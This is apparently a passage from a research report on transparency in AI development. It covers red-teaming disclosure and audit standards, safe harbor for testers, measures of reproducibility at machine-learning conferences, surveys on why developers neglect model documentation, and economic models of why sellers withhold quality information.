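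The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has published a disclosure standard called AEF-1. It requires reports to identify the evaluator, the scope of the test, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, and their payment can't depend on the results. SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against this standard.

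Brundage and colleagues want to go further and have independent auditors examine each frontier developer. An auditor's report would list the risks covered, anything left out and why (including any refusal of access), the conclusions with their reasoning and any reservations, and recommended fixes. It would also state one of four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible.

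Their list of contents has no separate entry for time or money spent. Feffer and colleagues had put the resources used first in their own minimum list, and they found no complete public cost for any of the six exercises they reviewed. A standard report would be more useful if it included both time and money, since outside groups can't plan a comparable test without knowing how much of each it takes.

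### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have a good security reason to keep some results private, since a full description of a successful attack can help someone repeat it. But this reason applies mainly to what the testers found, and hardly applies to their names, the hours they worked or the harms they were asked to look for. Feffer and colleagues regarded the cost of an exercise as relatively safe to publish, and wanted reports to identify any significant risks that the testers had knowingly left unexamined. Disclosing those risks is riskier because it could show attackers where to look, though naming a broad category would reveal less than naming a specific gap.

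Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a thorough tester may see trade secrets, customers' data or material covered by export controls. Brundage and colleagues reply that financial auditors and penetration testers already handle sensitive information under strict agreements. They propose that the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full report, while the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information but believe these explain only part of what is missing. They give no count to support this, and outsiders can't make one without knowing what the companies have left out.

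This arrangement also partly addresses the old warning that red-teaming shouldn't become an audit. Employees may be more candid about weaknesses if they expect only the scope and conclusions to be made public, rather than every finding. Brundage and colleagues also want to keep loosely structured red-teaming alongside formal procedures, because it can uncover failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

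Companies also change their models often, and an outside review of every change would delay products and take up the time of the few qualified testers. If only careful companies accept these delays, they lose ground to the others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things, such as a company's decision procedures, once or twice a year, examining major releases as they happen, and using software to watch for smaller changes. This would reduce the delay but not remove it. But speed is a poor excuse for leaving out the basic facts about a completed test, because the developer already knows most of them and could write them down in an hour.

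### Legal protection for outside testers

Outsiders can also test a released model without a contract, but researchers worry that the company will suspend their accounts or sue them. Companies' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, and probing a model for flaws may look just like misusing it.

Feffer and colleagues describe a case that shows why. Researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, told OpenAI, and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to work, which was more than most developers did in response to such papers at the time. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. The ban may deter some criminals, but it also exposes honest researchers to more risk if they check whether the fix worked.

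A safe harbor is a promise that people who act in good faith and follow stated rules will not be punished for testing. Brundage and colleagues propose that it protect testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Testers would have to disclose flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this without a new law by publishing what they allow, giving testers a way to report flaws and promising not to retaliate. Many software companies already have similar policies for people who report security flaws.

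One objection is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would make protection conditional and let testers show afterwards that they had met the conditions. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which are slow, but a company that sees someone extracting dangerous information has to decide within minutes whether to block the account. It could block first and restore access after a review, though this would interrupt honest testers' work.

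Auditors with contracts face a different legal risk. If a small firm publishes a critical report, a company whose share price falls could sue it for far more than its fee, so the firm may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But if auditors were protected too broadly and a model that had passed an audit caused serious harm, the developer might cite the audit in its defense while the auditor claimed immunity, leaving the victims with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore want any protection to be narrow enough that at least one of the two remains liable.

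## Reproducibility: a norm that partly took hold

Reproducibility has a clearer minimum requirement than red-teaming. Researchers either have released their code and data or they haven't, and readers can usually find out in a few minutes. Papers at the leading conferences meet this requirement much more often than they did ten years ago, which makes reproducibility a useful contrast to safety documentation.

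### Two early measurements

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, checked 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, for the information another team would need to repeat the work. The papers documented only 20% to 30% of the items on their list, and none documented all of them. Gundersen pointed out in an AAAI magazine that fewer than half stated the problem they were trying to solve. No paper would document every item on a long enough list, so the 20% to 30% figure is more informative than the lack of a complete paper.

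*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts, made between 2012 and 2017, to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from their text, without looking at the authors' code. A paper passed if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway for results such as large gains in speed. By that standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

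Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they were easy to read, gave their settings in full and included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in semi-formal steps. Raff never used the authors' code, which helps explain why releasing it made no significant difference. The year of publication made no difference either, although the oldest paper was from 1984. Pineau and colleagues add that 85% of attempts succeeded when the authors helped and only 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who know that their results hold up may be more willing to help, so the help itself may not explain the whole gap.

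Raff chose the papers out of personal interest, so the rate for the whole field could be quite different, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. Still, 63.5% is far above the 26% that Gundersen and Kjensmo inferred from documentation alone. The two studies covered different papers, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about judging from a paper's documentation whether its results can be reproduced.

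### The NeurIPS code policy

By 2019, the conferences had begun to ask for code. Pineau and colleagues compared three of them.

| Conference | Policy on code | Submitted papers with code | Accepted papers with code, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may upload it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and reviewers may take it into account | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for accepted papers but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

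Much of the one-year rise at NeurIPS, from under 50% to 74.4%, would probably have happened without the new policy, since ICML, the second-largest conference in the field, reached 67% in the same year with a softer one. The 40% and 74.4% figures for NeurIPS 2019 also aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all submissions and the second only accepted papers.

About 40% of authors stated at submission that they had provided code. For more than a quarter of those papers, no reviewer confirmed it, though some reviewers may not have looked. Reviewers noted in 5,298 cases that a paper came with code, looked at the code in 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished the paper had come with code.

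The checklist was less well received, and only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Some answers were also hard to believe. Researchers said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply to 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the quality of papers.

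### Eleven years of conference papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of long-term change. It analyzes the 52,328 non-theoretical papers among the 56,800 that AAAI, IJCAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS published from 2014 to 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded whether each paper documented its code, datasets, split between training and test data, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. The researchers checked the model against 160 papers they had labeled by hand and found its answers on code and data highly accurate.

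| What the paper documents | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code | 13% | 69% |
| At least one open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both code and open data | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Most of the change is in code sharing. A paper counted as having open data if it used a well-known public dataset, even one made by others, and two-thirds of papers already did so in 2014.

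The rise began before any of these conferences had a checklist. The share of papers with code grew by 4.2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, and by 5.8 points a year from 2019, when NeurIPS introduced the first checklist. At NeurIPS, growth hardly changed (5.0 points a year before and 4.9 after). Coakley and colleagues made the same comparison for all seven items at all five conferences, using the year when each conference introduced its checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement. Growth sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, which is no more than chance would produce.

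This is good evidence that checklists didn't start the trend, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. Growth in open data had to slow down as it approached 100%, whatever the conferences did. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, too few to establish a reliable trend. Growth in code sharing might also have slowed without the checklists, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

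Hardware reporting was the only item that improved faster at every conference afterward. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and then grew by 11.7. Describing hardware takes only one sentence, so it may be the kind of request that a checklist is good at enforcing.

### How Coakley and colleagues estimated reproducibility

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They calculated these figures by applying two success rates from an earlier replication study to each year's papers, without rerunning any experiments.

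Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could get the data, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that had shared only data (33%).

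| Type of paper | Share in 2014 | Share in 2024 | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and open data | 11% | 64% | 86% |
| Open data only | 57% | 27% | 33% |
| No open data | 32% | 9% | Unknown, adds nothing |
| **Estimated reproducible** | **28%** | **64%** | |

For 2024, the calculation is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64. (That 64% of papers also had both code and data is a coincidence.) The estimate treats all papers without open data as not reproducible. Excluding them would give 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a smaller improvement.

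The success rates are the weak point. They come from only seven papers in one group and 15 in the other, so their 95% confidence intervals run from about 49% to 97% and from about 15% to 58%. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and 78% if both were at the top. Gundersen and colleagues were also generous about partial success. They counted one paper as partly reproduced when only one of its 68 experiments had given a consistent result and seven had failed before the 40 hours ran out. Rates from papers of the early 2010s also may not hold for 2024, when many experiments need hardware that few outsiders have.

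Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain. It is much more certain that the share of reproducible papers has risen than how high it is. As long as a paper with code is easier to reproduce than one without, a large increase in code sharing has to raise that share.

### Links, repositories and working code

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, without checking where the link led. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) used software to find the likely code link in 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025, download each repository (the online folder that holds a project's files) and check its contents. Their 2024 counts for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS add up as follows.

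| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 8,908 | 100% |
| Likely link to code | 7,482 | 84% |
| Repository could be downloaded | 5,564 | 62% |
| Repository contained code for training or testing | 4,405 | 49% |
| Repository included the trained model | 1,755 | 20% |

Some of the links in the second row were to other people's tools, so not every drop in the count reflects a broken promise. But many links were dead, and some repositories contained only a short introductory file. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories that have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more.

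Their 49% is well below the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found for the same year. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences, and Hicsonmez and colleagues included theoretical papers, but too few to explain more than a few percentage points of the gap. If only about half of the papers had usable code, the calculation above would put the reproducible share for 2024 at roughly 54%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that code sharing declined in 2025. By their counts, the share of papers with code fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, and by about two points at CVPR and NeurIPS. It barely changed at ICLR and ICML. Code sharing at the machine-learning conferences seems to have leveled off at around half of all papers.

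Published code may still be hard to use. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) searched the GitHub repositories linked in conference papers for files that indicate good software engineering. In 2024, 95% of those from ICML had a README, but only about half had a license, without which others may view and copy the project on GitHub but have no general right to use it. Only 39% had a standard file listing the other software the project needs, although a single command can create one. About a quarter of code releases could be installed automatically, and very few included automated tests. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for a license and a list of required software, yet its papers provided the list no more often than ICML and ICLR papers did, and provided a license less often than either.

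Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge reasons for this. Tests of large neural networks are slow and expensive, research groups compete to publish first, and strict rules might lead some authors to withhold their code altogether. Untidy code may also matter less than it seems. Gundersen and colleagues found that poor documentation of the code didn't stop them from reproducing a paper, as long as the authors had shared the code, while poor documentation of the data usually did. However, they had only seven papers with code, and a team with 40 hours for each paper can work through messier code than an ordinary reader would.

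### Checklists that nobody verifies

Conferences rarely check what authors tell them. On the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not they provide code. An honest author can easily get this wrong, because people who know an experiment well tend not to notice the details they have left out.

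Authors also have a reason to answer yes. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to conferences on language processing. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, and some authors had given the same answer to every question. Better papers would earn more truthful "yes" answers, so the acceptance rates don't prove that reviewers rewarded box-ticking. But the identical answers suggest that some authors didn't read the questions.

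In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) point out that an author who invented every number in a paper could still tick "yes" on every checklist item. They want conferences to require a signed record, made by software that the author doesn't control, that ties the reported numbers to an experiment that took place. They have built such a system, so they have an interest in its adoption, and they concede that authors could still run experiments outside it and report only the best. Checklists are also meant to address forgetfulness, which is a different problem from fraud.

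Their stronger evidence comes from Olszewski and colleagues, who checked nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four computer security conferences for working code. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. The conferences had set up committees to evaluate such materials, but Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement afterward. At most venues these evaluations are optional and take place after acceptance, so authors lose little by skipping them.

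### Independent verification in alignment research

Releasing code lets others check a result, but somebody still has to check it, and this matters most where a mistaken claim of safety could do great harm. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in a pilot study of ten papers from alignment research, which tries to ensure that highly capable AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

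A result of zero out of ten is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If a share *p* of all alignment papers had independent verification, the chance of finding none with it among ten random papers would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| True share with independent verification | Chance of finding none in ten papers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 28% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share of alignment papers with independent verification. The pilot makes a share of one half very unlikely, but it can't distinguish one in a hundred from one in six. Finding none in 30 papers would lower the upper limit to about 11%, and Navaie is preparing a study of at least that size.

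Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the ten papers are a random sample and that the coding is correct. Navaie coded them alone, despite arguing that independent verification should be compulsory. The sample covered four branches of alignment research, one of which was represented by a single paper. The test was also hard to pass, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. Without a similar count for ordinary machine-learning papers, the pilot can't show that alignment research is any worse. Navaie fairly calls the figures indicative, but also writes that the practice "cannot be common", which is true only if one paper in four would count as common.

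### Why code sharing spread further than safety documentation

About half of recent papers at the main machine-learning conferences come with code, while only 17% of the model cards on Hugging Face in 2022 had a section on limitations. Part of this gap exists because conference authors have passed a demanding review, whereas anyone can upload a model. But that doesn't fully explain it, since most cards for the most popular models also lacked a limitations section.

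Four features of code sharing might explain why the norm partly took hold. Other researchers can see it, they can check it easily, it may be useful to the author, and it may earn citations. Researchers have directly measured only the effect on citations.

Several studies link releasing code to higher citation counts. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) re-examined the papers from the 2019 study and found that those with code and those that had proved reproducible gained citations faster. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. In *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020), papers from 2014 that shared code had a median of 67 citations, against 43 for the rest. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently came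 with code.

None of these studies was an experiment. Famous laboratories may share more code and be cited more whether or not they share it, and authors may put more effort into the code for their best work. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found 61% more citations a year for medical imaging papers that used public data, but made no causal claim because it couldn't adjust for the authors' reputations. Safety documentation shows a similar pattern, since well-documented models and datasets also have more downloads. A link with popularity therefore can't by itself explain why one practice spread further. The reason may be that citations do more than downloads to help researchers get jobs.

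Visibility doesn't distinguish the two practices very well either, since a missing model card is as easy to spot as a missing code link. It does help explain which parts of code sharing authors adopted. Links are more common than working repositories, and README files are far more common than tests or lists of required software. Authors have mostly adopted the parts that a reviewer sees first, but these also take the least work, and no study has separated the two explanations.

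Only the existence of code is easy to check. Hicsonmez and colleagues automated that check for tens of thousands of papers, but conferences generally don't run it. Confirming the results is much harder. Gundersen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours on a paper and failed half the time. Still, users who run bad code will often find out that it doesn't work, whereas nothing similar alerts them when a paragraph about a model's limitations is vague or incomplete.

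There is little direct evidence that sharing benefits authors in other ways. Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code, but those papers may have been better anyway. Few authors see much reuse of what they share. In the repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues examined, a fifth of the acknowledged projects received more than four-fifths of the acknowledgments.

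Companies are a useful test of the norm because they have the strongest reasons to keep code private. Coakley and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author had less documentation than academic papers until 2017 but have generally had more since 2018. Over the same period, industry's share of papers peaked and then fell. The researchers suggest that companies may now publish mainly the work they are willing to share. A company that wants to keep its code secret can choose not to submit a paper, and the statistics won't count it as failing to share. It can't avoid an audit of safety documentation this way, because it has to release a model to sell it.

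## Costs, incentives and what practitioners say

Researchers have asked developers why they don't write model cards, since the reason can't be inferred from a card's absence. The answers are much more about time and rewards than about secrecy. Economists have argued that developers should publish anyway, because customers ought to assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. That argument depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI.

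### A survey of people who publish and reuse models

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of 50 people who had published language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who had built such models into software on GitHub (consumers). The survey covered how respondents choose models, what they document, how they trace a model's origins and which rules they would welcome. Only 22% of the producers reported complete documentation for more than about four-fifths of their models.

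Producers also rated how often various barriers kept them from documenting a model completely.

| Barrier | Always or often | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 17.9% |
| Technical complexity of capturing all details | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 59.0% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 17.9% | 66.7% |
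| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| Worry about helping competitors | 12.8% | 82.1% |

The percentages correspond to 39 respondents, so 25 people blamed time pressure and five blamed competition. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 48% to 77% for time pressure and 6% to 27% for competition. They don't overlap, so time pressure clearly matters more than competition in this group, but the order of the barriers in between could easily differ in another sample.

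Few respondents feared competitors, but the fear was strong in those who did. Four of the 39 said it always stopped them, more than for any other barrier except time pressure. The survey is also poorly suited to measuring this fear, because everyone in it had already chosen to share a model openly, and the companies with the most valuable secrets mostly don't upload their best models to Hugging Face.

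Only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers took part. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer a 15-minute survey about it, which would make producers in general look more diligent than they are.

Consumers worried more about poor documentation than producers did. When asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 31.6% of consumers chose incomplete or unclear documentation, compared with 18% of producers. When information is missing, consumers search GitHub and research papers, ask other users, run small tests, or give up and pick another model. Missing documentation also affects producers, since many of them build on existing models. When producers tried to trace where a model came from, 40% ran into a base model that its creators had not documented.

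Some information exists but isn't where people look for it. Producers and consumers differed significantly on where 16 of 20 types of information should go. For example, 67.5% of producers describe their training settings in the README, while 42% of consumers expect them in a configuration file. The survey's wording may explain part of this mismatch. Producers most often put evaluation results in the README and consumers most often look for them in the model card, but on Hugging Face these are the same document.

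### What people say inside companies

Deadlines partly reflect what an employer rewards. Reuel and colleagues found little detail in developers' reports on social impacts, and they also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. One, who designs models at a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias got reasonable consideration but wasn't a priority, and that the political climate was a reason to downplay it. An employee of another company said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

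A university researcher suggested that developers report more on offensive content than on bias because their corporate customers worry about their reputations. Those customers already count toxic output as a business risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. If this explanation is right, companies' safety reports largely reflect what their customers worry about.

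Other interviewees described problems that better incentives wouldn't solve quickly. One said that good methods for evaluating most social impacts don't exist yet and take a long time to design. Another said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal even the zip code of a data center, which makes it hard to estimate a model's environmental impact. But developers reported environmental impacts in much more detail a few years ago, so difficulty can't explain why they stopped.

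Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies. The others, from nonprofits, universities and a civil society group, could speak about corporate motives only from the outside. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them charts of reporting trends before asking for explanations. They also suggested time, legal risk and reputational harm as examples of barriers. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some people in companies reason this way, but not of how many do.

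Employees were making similar complaints before ChatGPT existed. In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 people at one large technology company. Between two rounds of interviews, they asked each person to fill out a 51-question datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with. Most participants came away thinking well of documentation, but one said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

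The same employee later said documentation would be useful for staying out of trouble and for keeping colleagues from interrupting with questions, both of which benefit the writer. Participants thought much less about readers, and they didn't connect the documentation questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Five participants answered, in varying words, that there were no tasks their dataset shouldn't be used for.

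One team at the company had already begun documenting where its data came from without being required to. The team had previously developed a model with a dataset whose origins nobody had recorded, and a member described the data as useful in itself but useless without documentation. That experience gave the team its own reason to keep records.

In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) looked beyond the largest companies and heard much the same from their 24 interviewees, who included 12 from AI platform companies and four from consulting firms. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury" compared with building the product. A person in charge of documentation at a large corporation said the people who write model cards get very little out of them. Engineers regarded documentation as non-technical work that didn't count toward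 promotion. Chang and Custis also found that organizations were generally reluctant to reveal how their models work, a concern much less common among the Hugging Face producers.

All of the interviewees already worked on documentation in some way, so engineers in general may be even less enthusiastic. Some had found the work worthwhile. One engineer said that looking back at earlier projects saved a lot of time, and after a product manager presented the team's model cards at a company meeting, other teams soon asked how to make them.

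In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation proposals and 22 empirical studies. They concluded that organizations typically give documentation low priority unless a regulator or client asks for it, and that writers in a hurry skip questions or copy text from documents about other systems. They based these conclusions partly on both interview studies, so the review shows how well the findings fit together but adds little independent evidence about incentives.

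### What "no time" can mean

Someone who has no time to write a model card has usually given other work priority. That choice may be sensible, or a manager may have made it for them. A survey that offers "time pressure" as an answer can't distinguish a lack of time from a low priority.

When Liang and colleagues wrote cards for other people's models, each took about 40 minutes. Most of the producers in the 2026 survey publish between one and five models a year, so they would need at most about three hours and 20 minutes a year to write cards of that kind for all their models. This rough calculation suggests that priorities matter a good deal, since nearly everyone who trains models can find that much time in a year.

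However, that estimate covers only the writing. Testing whether a model works worse for older users, or how easily someone can misuse it, may take days or weeks. Lack of time could plausibly explain a thin limitations section, but it is a weak reason for omitting the model's intended use.

Even in a confidential survey, a producer may also find it more comfortable to cite time pressure than to admit to hiding a poor result or not caring about the people a model affects. Some employees won't know the real reason. An engineer may believe that a report never appeared because everyone was busy, when the legal department would have stopped it anyway.

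An experiment could show better than another survey whether developers neglect documentation because they lack time or because they give it low priority. Employers or funders could give randomly chosen developers a few paid hours for documentation and compare their cards with those of other developers. If the extra time hardly improved the cards, lack of time wasn't the main obstacle.

### Why silence should count as bad news

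In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the argument with students who can show employers their grades.

Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that a student who stays silent has about 2.9, the average of the rest. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 is then better off revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent students drops to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only students with the worst grades have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process "unraveling".

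The same reasoning applies to a developer with safety results. If customers treat a missing report as bad news, the developer with the best results will publish them, then the second best, and so on. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks readers to imagine a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's projected costs. A wary customer will wonder why the salesman chose that chart and what isn't on it.

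If this argument held for AI, nearly every developer would publish its safety results, and pledges and laws would be unnecessary. Most developers don't publish them, and sellers of other products often don't disclose quality either. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the failure of unraveling as one of the main theoretical questions about disclosure. With two simple changes, the argument predicts that many sellers will stay silent.

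### When publishing has a cost

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that publishing costs an amount *c*, which could include staff time, legal risk or help to competitors. Model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each developer knows its own model's quality, and customers pay what they believe a model is worth. A published report proves the model's quality. Developers whose models fall below some cutoff *T* will stay silent, and the cutoff follows in three steps.

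1. The silent models are spread evenly between 0 and *T*, so they are worth *T*/2 on average. Customers will pay *T*/2 for any of them.
2. A developer whose model has quality *T* can publish a report and sell the model for *T*, which leaves *T* − *c* after the cost.
3. At the cutoff, publishing and staying silent are equally good, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

A publishing cost of 0.2 therefore deters every developer with a quality below 0.4, or 40% of them. Customers pay 0.2 for each model whose developer doesn't publish. A developer with a quality of 0.3 would keep only 0.1 after publishing, so it does better by not publishing, while one with a quality of 0.5 would keep 0.3 and publishes. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes.

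The cost has to be judged against how much customers will pay for quality. For someone who gives a model away and earns nothing from extra users, 40 minutes of work can exceed the maximum. For a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue, the cost of writing a report is close to zero by comparison. If such a company stays silent because of costs, they must be larger ones, such as lost secrets, lawsuits or a delayed launch. This is one reason not to apply the answers of Hugging Face producers to the largest companies.

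The model also shows why developers as a group might prefer less disclosure. Customers pay an average of 0.5 per machine learning model whether or not anyone publishes, because good reports raise some prices and silence lowers others. When publishing costs 0.2 and 60% of developers do it, the industry spends an average of 0.12 per developer without raising its total revenue. Customers benefit if the reports help them choose well, but the model does not include that benefit.

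### When outsiders can't tell who ran a test

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers may stay silent even when disclosure is free. In his model, some sellers don't know their product's quality and can't prove that they don't know. A developer that withholds bad test results can therefore look the same as one that never ran the test.

Suppose 50 of 100 developers have test results, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Developers whose results fall below a cutoff *T* hide them.

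1. The silent developers are the 50 without results, whose models are worth 0.5 on average, and 50 × *T* developers who are hiding results, whose models are worth *T*/2 on average.
2. Customers can't tell them apart, so they pay the overall average, (50 × 0.5 + 50*T* × *T*/2) ÷ (50 + 50*T*), which simplifies to (1 + *T*²) ÷ (2 + 2*T*).
3. A developer exactly at the cutoff gets the same price either way, so *T* equals this average. Multiplying out gives *T*² + 2*T* = 1.
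4. The positive solution is *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 41% of the developers with results therefore hide them. Out of 100 developers, 71 stay silent, 50 because they have nothing to report and 21 because they are hiding their results. Customers who assumed the worst about all 71 would be wrong about most of them.

The same steps work for any share *p* of developers without results, and the cutoff becomes √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*).

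| Developers without results | Cutoff below which the others hide theirs | Silent developers who are hiding results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

If just one developer in 100 hasn't run the test, 9% of the others can hide their results, because customers can't tell whether a silent developer has tested. But when testing is that common, customers pay only 0.09 for a model with no reported result. When few developers test, customers think almost as well of a developer who reports nothing as of an average one.

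Dye's model describes safety testing well, because outsiders often can't tell an untested AI system from one whose results are private. If developers had to state truthfully whether they had run each major test, those withholding bad results could no longer be mistaken for developers that hadn't run the test, and unraveling could start again.

Forcing developers to publish the results of every test they run could have a perverse effect, however. In the example with 50 untested developers, a developer that runs the test and may hide a bad result can expect an average price of 0.59, compared with 0.41 if it never tests. Under a rule that all results must be public, customers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested and would pay 0.5 for its model. Testing would also bring 0.5 on average, so developers would gain nothing by it. Lawmakers who want the results would have to require the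 test as well. (The example ignores the other main reason to test a model, which is to fix what the test finds.)

### How far the assumptions fit AI

Unraveling requires customers who notice a missing report and value the product less because of it. Some say they do. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 37.5% of consumers called documentation critical when choosing a model, a larger share than for any other factor except model size. One consumer wrote that if doubts remained after checking papers and code, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". But these are self-reports, and in the one experiment where researchers added cards to existing models, the cards raised downloads in only one of two batches.

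Many other readers read little of the documentation. An employee in the study by Heger and colleagues said that most colleagues glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask their questions. This works reasonably well within a company, where the dataset's creator is easy to reach, but a hospital that downloads a stranger's model can't arrange such a meeting.

Even careful customers penalize a product only for things they care about. They want to know whether a model is accurate and fast, and companies publish capability results at release far more often than risk results. The people a biased model harms usually aren't its customers, so attention from buyers won't make companies disclose information that matters only to other people.

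The argument also requires reports that customers can trust. In the notes, Smith assumes that disclosures are truthful, perhaps because an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps sellers honest. AI has few such checks. The worry consumers named most often in the 2026 survey, at 42.1%, was that a model wouldn't perform as its developer claimed. Consumers can test performance by running the model, but they can't check a claim about red-teaming that way, so they have little reason to punish a developer for omitting one.

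Legal and reputational risk can encourage companies to run evaluations but discourage them from publishing the results. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that one motive for running evaluations was to "reduce risk surface", because the results let a company decide how much risk to accept. The company gets that benefit even if it keeps the results private. If many companies test privately for this reason, the industry ends up in Dye's situation, where outsiders don't know which companies have results.

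Reuel and colleagues suggest that some forms of documentation have seen little use because developers worry about revealing potentially unlawful uses of data. Developers of excellent models may have that worry too, so customers can't conclude that a model is bad because its training data isn't described. However, an engineer in the study by Heger and colleagues hoped that datasheets would make colleagues less afraid of a disciplinary hearing for using data wrongly. Inside a company, such a record shows that an employee followed the rules, but if it were public, it could also help someone sue.

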